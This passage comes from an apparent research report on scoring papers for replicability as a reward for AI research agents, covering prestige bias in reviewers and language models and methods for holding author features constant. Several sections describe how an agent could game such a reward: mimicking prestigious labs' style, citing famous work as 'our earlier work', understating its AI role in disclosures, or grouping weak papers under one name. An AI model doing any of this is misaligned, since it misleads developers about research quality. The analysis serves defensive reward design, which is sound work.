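Interactions do the most harm in training because they can lead the agent to learn the wrong improvements. Saturation mostly makes learning slower or noisier. Missing values matter less if the author's record stays the same, since they only add another offset in an additive model. They are more serious if the model also has interactions, because the agent then learns from a part of the model that was fitted on little data. Thresholds have no effect unless the developer turns the score into a pass/fail reward, when they can remove the learning signal entirely.

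Different offsets can make a worse agent score higher than a better one. Giving every agent's paper the same author record removes differences in additive offsets, including offsets caused by missing values. Interactions can still favor whichever agent makes the improvements that the model happens to reward for that author. Saturation shrinks the gaps between agents' scores but doesn't change their order.

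Deciding what to trust is the most vulnerable use because it depends on the probability itself, which an offset changes directly. Missing values are the main concern here because their effect on an AI author's score can be large and may go in either direction, and a threshold then turns that error into a decision to accept or reject the paper. Saturation does no harm by itself here, because if a finding really has a 95% chance of replicating, better evidence can raise that chance by at most five percentage points.

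## Does hiding names and journals work when a language model reads the paper?

Hiding the author and journal keeps a language model from giving a paper credit for them directly, as several models do when this information is shown. But the text still contains clues about who wrote the paper, and the model may even have memorized it. An agent that writes the text controls many of those clues, so hiding a fixed feature can replace it with a guess that the agent can influence.

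### What a famous name does to human reviewers

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how an author's name affects peer review. They used a finance paper by two of the team, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The two worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain any difference. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, showing each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. No draft was online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

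The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an anonymous invitation and could see a name only on the manuscript itself.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, even though the data were the same in every version. That judgment is close to what a replicability score is meant to estimate.

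That comparison used only one paper, and the contrast between a Nobel laureate and a beginner is extreme. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search. Two reviewers of each paper could see who the authors were and two could not, although 47 papers received only three reviews. The team used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the other reviewers favored certain authors.

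When reviewers could see who wrote a paper, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top university and 2.10 times as high for those from a top technology company. A paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review would have a chance of about 41%, 40% or 47%, respectively. Part of the difference may arise because reviewers volunteered for papers, and those who could see the authors chose differently.

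### Swapping names for a language model

Researchers can run cleaner tests on a language model because it can review the same paper hundreds of times without remembering the earlier versions. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 330 economics papers in 27 versions each. One version was anonymous, 20 carried different authors' names and six carried different universities. The models rated each version from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (accept as is).

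The table shows how much each name or university changed the rating compared with the anonymous version. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Added to the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economist | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Top female economist | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
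| Random male name | +0.09* | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10* | −0.08* | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |

A top male economist's name raised GPT-4o mini's scores by more than the 0.30-point gap between papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those ranked 51 to 75. Famous names barely changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores, but some universities did. In the results of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, random names led to small significant increases for GPT-4o mini and a small decrease for Claude, although they write that random names made no difference.

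Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, also found that GPT-4o mini favored papers with a named author. They used only ten papers, all from the journal *PNAS*, but collected 402,500 responses by varying the author's name and university. In the role of reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the paper named an author, and its average rejection rate was 6.7%. With this model, an anonymous AI paper would therefore be at a disadvantage against a signed human one.

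University prestige had a smaller effect in that experiment. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The reduction in the editor's score remained statistically significant in all three broad fields after correction for multiple tests, but the effects on rejection were mostly too uncertain to rely on. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers, because the ten papers tested had already appeared in a leading journal.

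In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They presented each paper as coming from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. When the models gave whole-number ratings, most comparisons were ties. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave both universities the same rating in 94.2% of comparisons, favored the higher-ranked one in 4.3% and favored the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap, favoring the higher-ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%.

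A model can have a preference that its whole-number ratings don't show. Before it gives a rating, a model assigns a probability to each possible one, and the team used these probabilities to calculate an expected rating. Ministral 8B's expected ratings favored the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. These percentages don't measure the size of the preference, because even a difference of 0.01 counts as favoring one university. A reward is usually a continuous number like the expected rating, so it could be biased even if a developer finds no bias in the model's stated ratings.

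The same team tested something closer to an h-index by describing the author as having either 100 publications in top venues or none. Every model favored the author with 100 publications in at least 20% of comparisons and rarely favored the one with none. The models also tended to rate papers higher when the author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate.

One recent experiment found that the author's university had no effect on language models' reviews. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with an author from a prestigious university and 7.38 with an author from an obscure one. Pixtral's averages, in the same order, were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The university also did not affect how many of the errors planted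 in the papers the models found.

This null result is less reassuring than it seems because the models hardly distinguished between papers. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including one that human reviewers had given an average of 3.4, so there was little room for bias to appear in the scores. The models also missed nearly 88% of the planted errors under ordinary instructions. The obscure universities were invented, so they had no reputation that the models could have learned.

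These experiments show that visible prestige can raise a language model's rating of a paper, though the size of the effect varies by model and is often small. They measured ratings of quality or suitability for publication, not predictions of replication. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

### Telling the model that an AI wrote the paper

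*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested a label that matters more to a research agent, a statement of how a work's authors had used AI. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, code or research changed AI reviewers' ratings by −0.07 to +0.13 points compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. None of these differences was significant.

Naming an AI as the author lowered every reviewer's rating. The drop ranged from 0.22 points, for Haiku when it wrote a review first, to 4.12 points, for Flash when it gave only a rating. Ratings for work attributed to a research agent fell between those for AI assistance and AI authorship, and three reviewers rated such work significantly lower than work without AI.

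If the developer attaches the same label to every draft, the label lowers AI papers' scores by a fixed amount relative to human papers. If the agent writes the disclosure statement itself, it can raise its score by describing its work as assistance, so the reward would encourage it to understate its role.

Human readers may react differently. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who were told that a research abstract involved AI assistance expressed more trust in it, and a lack of disclosure often made them suspicious. This is consistent with the results for AI reviewers, who were neutral about AI assistance but objected to AI authorship.

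Removing the label may not hide that an AI wrote the paper. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave their four models 120 unlabeled AI-generated papers along with the human ones and asked how likely each was to be written by AI. GPT-4o mini told them apart best. Gemma gave its highest AI ratings to human papers from unranked journals. If a model penalizes work it rates as likely AI-written, such mistakes would also lower some human authors' scores. The AI papers were probably easier to spot than a modern agent's would be, since they averaged 1,427 words, compared with about 12,300 for the whole collection.

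### What remains after the names are gone

A developer can blind a language model more strictly than they could a human reviewer, because a model without web access sees only the text it receives. Howell and colleagues recommend blinding the model over telling it to be fair, because earlier research found that such instructions had unreliable effects.

Deleting the author line is not enough, because the reference list may contain many papers by the same group and the acknowledgments may name its university or funder. Alharbi therefore removed both, and cropped page headers that named the conference. But without the references, a model cannot check whether the paper cites earlier work that contradicts its claim, and a replicability score loses several of the features that ranked highest in Wu and colleagues' study.

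Other clues are part of the research itself. Describing a rare instrument or a private dataset narrows the possible authors to those with access, but a reader needs that description to judge the methods. The topic may narrow them further if only a few groups work on it. Tomkins and colleagues accept that nobody could anonymize work on a large, well-known software system.

Software can use such clues to identify authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Provost in which automated methods identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40% to 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Blinding is therefore least effective for researchers with the longest publication records, whose reputations are the most important to hide.

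A language model may also recognize the paper itself. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten papers, GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of them. The journal published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints, working papers or news reports had appeared earlier. The team then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Because the test covered only ten papers, the true recognition rate for similar work could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

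A language model's training data may include the papers that developers use to train and test a replicability score, since many of them are well known. It may even include reports that a particular study failed to replicate. If the model uses this information, it will seem better at predicting replication than it will be on papers that an agent has just finished, which can't have been in its training data. This can happen even if the developer has removed every name.

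### Journal prestige in anonymous text

The text also contains information about where a paper is likely to appear. In their first experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues removed author and journal names from 1,000 papers in 100 ranked economics journals. All four models still gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. Gemma's ratings hardly varied with journal rank when it received 1% or less of the text, but they clearly varied when it received half or all of it.

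The team concludes that the models can recognize better research. That may be right, but the replication studies described earlier give no good evidence that findings in higher-ranked journals are more reliable. A replicability score that relies on the same qualities of the text could favor the papers that prestigious journals publish, even when journal names are hidden.

When papers from top institutions do better even with names hidden, it is hard to tell whether readers recognized prestige or quality. ICLR hides authors' names from its reviewers, but *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) reports that in 2021 the conference accepted 55.7% of borderline papers with an author from a top institution and 45.2% of the others. The people making the final decisions may have known or guessed who the authors were. They may also have noticed strengths that the reviewers' scores didn't reflect and that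 are more common in papers from top institutions.

### How an agent could exploit the guess

If a developer hides the author's h-index and the scoring model guesses the author's standing from the text, the agent writing the paper can influence that guess. It could copy a leading laboratory's style, refer to a famous group's papers as "our earlier work", or mention expensive equipment. Blinding then removes the direct effect of the author's name but replaces it with a guess that is easier to game.

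The swap experiments above do not measure this risk, because they changed only the author details. An invented reference to "our earlier work" could still change a model's assessment even if the author line has no effect on it. The risk is smaller if prestige has little effect on the model, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's weak response to famous names is a good sign, at least for that model.

### Text and metadata

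Hiding names and journals would be less useful if the text predicted replication only because it revealed the same information. Before scoring 14,126 psychology papers, Yang, Wu Youyou and Uzzi built a model that predicted replication from a paper's text. According to the abstract reproduced in *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), a news item from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the model's accuracy on papers outside the training data was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was more accurate when trained on the text than on the reported statistics.

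The researchers looked for bias by topic, journal and discipline and found no evidence of it. This supports using text, but it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as the link with writing style that Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found in the team's later model.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, compared text and metadata directly. They collected 299 replications in psychology and behavioral economics, of which 42% succeeded. The metadata included the original p-value, effect size and sample size, the paper's topic and citations, and the proportion of authors who were full professors. It also covered the replication itself, such as whether the original authors had advised the team.

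The researchers represented the text in two ways. For embeddings, a program learned to describe each word by 100 numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, and the researchers averaged these numbers over the whole text. For text features, they counted words in categories such as certainty and positive emotion, and measured readability and narrative structure. They trained a regression model on about 80% of the studies, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits.

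The table gives the average AUC for three amounts of text. The abstract column uses only 260 studies, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Inputs | Description of the tested study | Whole article | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Text embeddings only | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
| Text features only | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.572 |
| Metadata and embeddings | 0.721 | 0.714 | 0.675 |
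| Metadata and text features | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.665 |
| Metadata and all text | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.666 |

Adding the full text of the tested study to the metadata raised the AUC from 0.696 to 0.725. The gain is modest, and the combined model did better in only 70% of the random splits. Adding the abstract did not help, which is a reason for caution about scores based only on abstracts.

The text helped much more when the team trained the models on papers from before 2012 and tested them on 63 later studies. The AUC was 0.673 with metadata alone and 0.820 with all the text from the tested study added. This is a single split with a small test set, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

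Adding the text also raised the correlation between the model's predictions and prediction-market prices for 99 studies from 0.51 to 0.61. Herzenstein and colleagues conclude that traders had picked up on the same signals in the text. But they had trained the model on data that included the outcomes of those 99 studies. Market prices partly track the outcomes, so a model that fits the outcomes more closely would tend to match the prices better anyway.

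### Why similar accuracy does not mean the same information

Text embeddings (0.703) and metadata (0.696) were almost equally accurate by themselves, but this doesn't show that the text merely repeats the metadata, or that a developer can replace one with the other and lose nothing. Two forecasters who each get 70 of 100 claims right may be right about the same 70, or they may share only 40 correct answers and each get 30 that the other misses.

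Combining metadata and embeddings gives a better indication of how much their information overlaps. If each source's scores follow bell curves and the two make independent errors, AUCs of 0.696 and 0.703 should combine to about 0.77. If they contain identical information, the combined AUC should stay near 0.70. It was 0.721, which suggests considerable overlap but also some separate information. This is only a rough guide, because a model with more inputs is harder to train on so few studies and may not use all the information available.

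These results are also weak evidence about author reputation. The metadata left out the authors' h-index and university rank but included the p-value and effect size, which predict replication better. The metadata's AUC of 0.696 therefore doesn't measure how much predictive performance a developer would lose by hiding reputation, and the text's similar AUC doesn't show that the text reveals who the authors are. Leaving reputation out of training can also change the weights of the remaining features, a separate problem from what the model can infer from the text.

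A small comparison within papers suggests that the text features reflect more than who wrote the paper. Six articles in the collection each had at least one study that replicated and one that did not. Between these two groups of studies, 26 of 62 text features differed by at least a moderate amount, 20 of them in the same direction as in the full data. Author reputation cannot explain differences within an article, since its studies share the same authors and journal, but six articles are too few for a formal test.

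Studies that replicated tended to use more numbers, quantities and words expressing certainty. Those that failed to replicate tended to be vaguer and more positive, and to use "we" more. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors' wording reveals how confident they are in a result. An AI agent can easily add numbers and remove enthusiastic adjectives without doing a better study. The researchers recommend updating the model as new replications appear, partly because authors may change how they write once they know the findings.

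### QED, a blinded score for biology papers

The QED Score uses AI to rate the originality and validity of a paper's findings, and hides the authors, their institutions and their countries from the AI. According to The Scientist, biologist Oded Rechavi and his team scored 57,455 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv between May 2025 and April 2026. Rechavi's company, QED Science, developed the tool, and the evidence for its accuracy comes from his team's own white paper.

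The team checked nearly 5,000 QED Scores, including those of almost 3,000 preprints that journals had since published. Preprints with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. The team also paired high-scoring preprints from lower-ranked journals with low-scoring ones from higher-ranked journals and asked experts which in each pair was better. The experts chose the higher-scoring preprint 75% of the time.

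This suggests that the score can identify work that experts value and journals overlook. It does not show that the findings replicate, because the team compared the scores with journal rank and expert opinion, not with replication results. Original findings may even be less likely to replicate, since surprising findings are often less likely to be true. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich who has no connection with the company, thinks the score could be a useful alternative to journal rank but probably measures only one aspect of a paper's value.

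## Should a reward model leave these features out or hold them constant?

A developer who doesn't want authors' prestige to affect an agent's reward can leave it out when training the reward model, or hold it constant by training the model with it and then giving every paper the same prestige value when scoring. Holding it constant is better if there are enough replications to train on, because leaving it out shifts part of its effect onto writing habits that prestigious authors share, which an agent can copy. With only about 140 replications, the two methods do about equally well. Developers should leave out journal rank and citation counts in any case. None of the studies below compared the methods on a research agent, so these conclusions rest on calculations and on evidence from other kinds of scoring.

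### A worked example

Suppose a finding's chance of replicating depends on two features:

replication probability = 0.30 + 0.20*s* + 0.10*z*

Here *s* is 1 if the paper has a certain writing cue, such as exact numbers in the abstract, and 0 if it doesn't. *z* is 1 if the authors are prestigious and 0 if they are not. Half of all papers have the cue. Prestigious authors wrote 80% of the papers with the cue and 20% of the papers without it.

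| Type of paper | Share of human papers | Replication probability |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, little-known authors | 40% | 0.30 |
| No cue, prestigious authors | 10% | 0.40 |
| Cue, little-known authors | 10% | 0.50 |
| Cue, prestigious authors | 40% | 0.60 |

A model trained on both features gives the cue its correct weight of 0.20. A model trained without *z* can only compare papers that have the cue, which replicate 58% of the time, with papers that lack it, which replicate 32% of the time. It therefore gives the cue a larger weight:

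weight without *z* = 0.20 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.26

The extra 0.06 is omitted-variable bias, the error in one feature's weight caused by leaving out a correlated feature that also predicts the outcome. The bias would be zero if prestige did not predict replication or were equally common with and without the cue.

The larger weight makes sense for human papers, because the cue also indicates who wrote them. But an agent's authors stay the same whatever it writes. If it adds the cue to a paper by little-known authors, the score rises by an extra 0.06 that reflects author prestige. When the developer leaves out a fixed feature, the agent can therefore gain part of that feature's effect by changing the text.

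That bonus can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has time either to add the cue or to improve a measurement, and the model correctly values the improvement at 0.23. The agent will improve the measurement if the cue is worth 0.20, but will add the cue if it is worth 0.26.

Even the weight of 0.20 may not be causal, since careful researchers may simply tend to report exact numbers. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes experiments that measure the effect of one attribute of a text by generating texts at random from chosen attributes. Such an experiment is unnecessary for a cue that is only wording, because rewording a finished study cannot change whether its finding replicates. Holding prestige constant removes 0.06 of the agent's undeserved bonus and leaves the other 0.20.

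### Fixing the value after training

The method comes from economics. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, asked how to build a model when the law forbids using race, gender or age but other inputs are correlated with them. They proposed a way to keep those other inputs from acting as proxies while losing less accuracy than dropping them all would. They illustrated it with data from a system for profiling unemployed workers.

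Yang and Dobbie (2020) apply the method to courts in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. The developer first trains the model with the sensitive feature, so that the other features' weights don't include its effect. When making predictions, the developer then replaces each person's value for that feature with the population average. In the example above, that average is 0.5, so every paper without the cue scores 0.35 and every paper with it scores 0.55.

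Yang and Dobbie give an example with 100 people, half Black and half white, in which a model predicts who will miss a court date. Forty of the 50 Black people have a criminal record, compared with 15 of the 50 white people. A criminal record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk if the model includes race and 70.7 if it doesn't. The formula for omitted-variable bias explains the difference. Of the people with a record, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of those without one. Multiplying that gap by the weight for race, 0.330, gives about 17 percentage points. Yang and Dobbie point out that this arithmetic holds whether or not any of the weights are causal.

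All eight criminal-justice tools they reviewed leave race out. *Big Data and Discrimination*, a law review article, likewise warns against relying on exclusion. In its simulation based on real mortgage data, restricting a model's inputs could have little effect on disparities or even widen price gaps.

Yang and Dobbie also tested the method on 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial. Race had a weight of only 3.5 percentage points, so leaving it out changed the other weights slightly. Without race in the model, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. They then simulated releasing the half of the men with the lowest predicted risk. The share who would have missed court was 8.38% with race left out of the model and 8.40% with race held constant.

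In the worked example, the model's Brier score on human papers is 0.2290 when it uses each paper's real *z*, 0.2306 when *z* is left out, and 0.2315 when *z* is held at 0.5. A developer who compared the last two scores would choose to leave prestige out. That model scores better because its inflated weight on the cue helps predict which human papers replicate, but the same weight gives the agent too much reward.

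If an agent's papers all carry the same author record and the model is additive, the real *z* adds the same amount to every draft's score, so replacing it with a constant doesn't change how the drafts compare. The benefit then comes entirely from the training step. The constant matters when comparing papers by different authors, when applying a score threshold, and when the agent can add a well-known co-author.

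### Choosing the constant

In an additive model, changing the constant shifts every score by the same amount. Setting *z* to 0 gives 0.30 without the cue and 0.50 with it, and setting *z* to 1 gives 0.40 and 0.60, so the cue adds 0.20 either way. The shift still matters to someone who reads the score as a probability, so the average of *z* is a reasonable default.

The choice affects the agent's incentives if the model contains an interaction, which earlier came up as a source of distortion. Suppose the formula is:

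replication probability = 0.30 + 0.10*s* + 0.10*z* + 0.20*sz*

| Treatment of *z* | Score without the cue | Score with the cue | Value of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Held at 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Held at an even average | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Left out of training | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The agent can get three times as much reward for the same cue if the developer holds *z* at 1 instead of 0. Leaving *z* out increases the reward for the cue even more than using either constant.

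An average can also cause trouble in a model built from decision trees. No author in the example has a prestige of 0.5, and a tree that splits papers into "0.5 or below" and "above 0.5" will treat 0.5 as 0. The cue would then be worth 0.10 instead of 0.20. The developer can avoid this by scoring each paper twice, with *z* at 0 and at 1, and averaging the two scores. If only 30% of the relevant authors were prestigious, a weighted average would make the cue worth 0.16.

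Yang and Dobbie's second method trains a model on one group and applies it to everyone. For a replicability score, that could mean training only on papers by little-known authors, which amounts to setting *z* to 0 and allowing every interaction. The weights can be quite different from those of a model trained on everyone. In the New York data, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 1.2 points when they trained on white defendants alone, compared with 2.6 points when they trained on everyone and included race. The method also discards data. White defendants made up only 24% of the sample, which still left 63,880 people, but nobody has that many replications to train on.

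No constant is correct for every purpose. If the cue is easy to copy, 0 is the cautious choice in this example because it gives the smallest reward for copying, though the opposite could be true of another cue. A developer should choose the value before seeing how it affects the agent's scores. The software's default for a missing record is a poor choice because it may lie outside the range of real authors' values, as Wu and colleagues' university code of 2 does.

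With only 139 papers, it is safer to leave the interaction out of the model, because chance alone can easily produce one.

### Holding length constant

Developers of language models have used the same method to correct for answer length. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges whether a tested model's answers to 805 instructions are better than a baseline model's. The judge favored longer answers, so developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) predicted the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction was. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the results.

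Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the models tested, the relative variation caused by such instructions fell from 25% to 10%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with human votes on a public site from 0.94 to 0.98.

This is good evidence that the method can make a score harder to game, but the tested model controls length, unlike prestige. Dubois and colleagues held length constant to stop models from exploiting it directly. When the model can't change a feature, a developer holds it constant mainly to get the right weights for other features.

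A model's developer could also exploit the correction. If a model cut short the answers it was going to get wrong, the correction would attribute its failures to length. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how much the correction could attribute to length. A similar trick could work if a developer retrained the score on an agent's own papers and let the agent choose the authors. The agent could put its weakest papers under one little-known name, and holding prestige constant would then discount their failures as an effect of the name.

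The correction also needs varied data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. For prestige, the training data must include papers that have the cue but little-known authors, and papers that have prestigious authors but not the cue. If every paper with the cue had prestigious authors and no other paper did, the data would establish only that the two features together add 0.30, and the model could assign all or none of that to the cue.

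### Newer corrections for reward models

*SteerRM* (2026) divides earlier corrections for length, formatting and similar biases into changes to a reward model's training and adjustments to its scores afterward. Holding a feature constant involves both kinds of correction. Most newer methods address a harder problem, in which the reward model picks up the unwanted feature from the text and the developer has no separate input to hold constant.

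Several methods try to separate what should affect the reward from what should not. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, 2025) treat a text as the product of hidden variables, some relevant to quality and some spurious. They prove that a model can recover the relevant variables under their assumptions, and they train the reward model on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a similar separation and reports that, on mathematics problems, its rewards depend much less on length than those of other reward models.

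Other methods edit a reward model after training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons whose activity is strongly correlated with a known bias and suppress them during scoring. They edited fewer than 2% of the neurons. Language models trained on preferences from small reward models edited this way did about as well on two benchmarks as those trained on preferences from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses rewritten answers to learn how a reward model represents attributes such as length and confidence, then selects which of them should count for less on each new dataset.

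A developer could try the same edits on neurons that track an author's prestige, but picking those neurons by correlation is risky. In the worked example, prestige and the cue have a correlation of 0.6, so a neuron that responds only to the cue could look like a prestige neuron. Suppressing it would also remove the cue's own 0.20.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes another approach, adding training examples that break the link between a spurious attribute and the reward. For author names, the obvious way to do this is to copy each paper, attach a random author and keep the original replication result. The model would learn to ignore names, but it would also give the cue a weight of 0.26, the same as if the developer had left prestige out. This is because randomizing the names removes the information about which of the cue's successes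 were due to prestige.

Removing one bias can also lead the agent to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and penalized long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. They also reviewed 30 published bias corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it or overcorrected.

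This danger is smaller for a feature the agent can't change, because the agent wasn't putting effort into changing it. The danger is greater if the agent had been raising its score by adding famous co-authors. Once the developer holds prestige constant, the agent will look for other ways to raise its score, and changing writing cues may be the easiest.

### Flexible models and adversarial removal

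Holding a feature constant works most reliably in a simple regression. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who tested the method with lasso, a regression that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The model kept race in some random training samples and dropped it in others, and the weight on race varied even when it was kept. With lasso, the cue's weight in the worked example would jump between about 0.20 and 0.26 depending on the sample.

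Models that only shrink weights have a milder version of this problem. If a penalty on large weights cuts the weight for prestige from 0.10 to 0.05, the cue's weight rises to 0.23, and half the bias returns. The developer can prevent this by exempting prestige from the penalty.

Yang and Dobbie suggest cleaning the other inputs before giving them to a flexible model, though they say this needs more work. The developer subtracts from each input the part that the sensitive feature predicts. In the worked example, 80% of prestigious authors' papers have the cue, so the cleaned cue for these papers is 0.2 if the cue is present and −0.8 if it is absent. Only 20% of other authors' papers have the cue, so their values are 0.8 and −0.2. The cleaned cue is uncorrelated with prestige, and a linear model gives it the correct weight of 0.20.

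A decision tree could still recover prestige perfectly, because each of the four values belongs to only one kind of author. If the developer also does the subtraction when scoring new papers, a prestigious author's paper will get 0.12 less than an identical paper by someone else. Subtracting the same number from every new paper avoids this in the linear model.

A more ambitious method is adversarial removal, in which the developer trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the authors' prestige from the reward model's internal representation of a paper. At the same time, the developer trains the reward model to predict replication while making the adversary's predictions fail. The developer can train the adversary on millions of papers because it needs only author records, not replication results.

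But one adversary may succeed where another fails. With the cleaned cue above, an adversary using linear regression would do no better than chance, while one using a decision tree would always be right. A developer therefore needs to try several kinds of adversary after training, and even then some information may remain. The tests with hidden names showed that a paper's text contains many traces of who wrote it.

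Removing every trace of an author's prestige can also do damage. An adversary can guess prestige correctly 80% of the time from the original cue, so the reward model would have to ignore the cue completely. This is good for training an agent if the cue is only wording, which should earn no reward, but if the cue is a larger sample, ignoring it removes a reason to do better research.

### Author details missing from the data

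A developer can hold constant only what the data record. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study what happens when a language model moves to new data and something it cannot observe has changed. This could be, for example, an unrecorded attribute of the writer, or information in the text that is lost when the model turns the text into numbers.

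They derive a limit on the resulting error in a model's estimated performance:

error ≤ *ρ* × *C*_Y × *C*_D × *σ* × *ν*

The first three terms describe the missing variables. *C*_Y measures how much they would improve the prediction of the outcome, and *C*_D measures how much they would add to what the text shows about how the old and new data differ. The term *ρ* measures how closely these two kinds of missing information are related. The developer can estimate the other two terms from the data: *σ* measures how poorly the observed text predicts the outcome, and *ν* measures how much the old and new texts differ. Because the terms are multiplied, an unrecorded author attribute does no harm if it is unrelated to replication or if it is distributed the same way among the agent's papers as in the old data.

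The second condition is unlikely to hold when a score trained on human papers is applied to an agent's papers. In the worked example, suppose the agent writes for little-known authors and includes the cue in every paper. A model trained without prestige predicts that 58% of the agent's findings will replicate, but only 50% will, even if the cue is as informative as it was in human papers.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on altered competition mathematics problems, and it performed worse than a standard correction for the observable differences predicted. They also trained smaller models for the worst case within an assumed limit on the strength of the missing variables. Raising this limit improved results on two real datasets up to a point, then made the models worse. The experiments did not involve research papers, and a developer still has to guess how strong the missing variables are.

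Recording prestige inaccurately is only slightly better than not recording it. Suppose the database puts 20% of papers in the wrong prestige group at random. Training with these errors lowers the cue's weight only from 0.26 to 0.244, which removes about a quarter of the bias. An average h-index is at best a rough measure of an author's standing, so holding it constant may correct less than a developer expects.

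### When leaving a feature out is better

The more inputs a model has, the less certain each weight becomes, especially if the inputs are correlated. Including prestige removes the bias in the cue's weight but makes it noisier. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the cue's weight, from both bias and chance, for three sizes of training set. The sizes match the 139 papers Wu and colleagues used, the 274 claims in SCORE and the 402 replications Chakravorti and colleagues used.

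| Training papers | Typical error, prestige left out | Typical error, prestige included |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 274 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 402 | 0.077 | 0.060 |

With 139 papers, the two methods are equally accurate. With 402, including prestige reduces the typical error by more than a fifth. These figures are for a model with only two inputs and correctly recorded prestige. A model with 41 inputs would have noisier weights.

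They also assume that prestige adds 10 percentage points to the chance of replication, which is probably too much. Dougherty and Horne's estimates for author citations and institutional prestige were both close to zero. If prestige added 3 points, leaving it out would inflate the cue's weight by only 0.018, and a developer would need about 1,600 replications before including it helped. None of the training sets described so far is close to that size.

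Leaving a feature out is also simpler, because the developer doesn't have to match authors to a database, decide what to do about missing records or defend the choice of constant. For author reputation and institution, these advantages may well be reason enough to leave them out until more replications are available.

### Why journal rank is different

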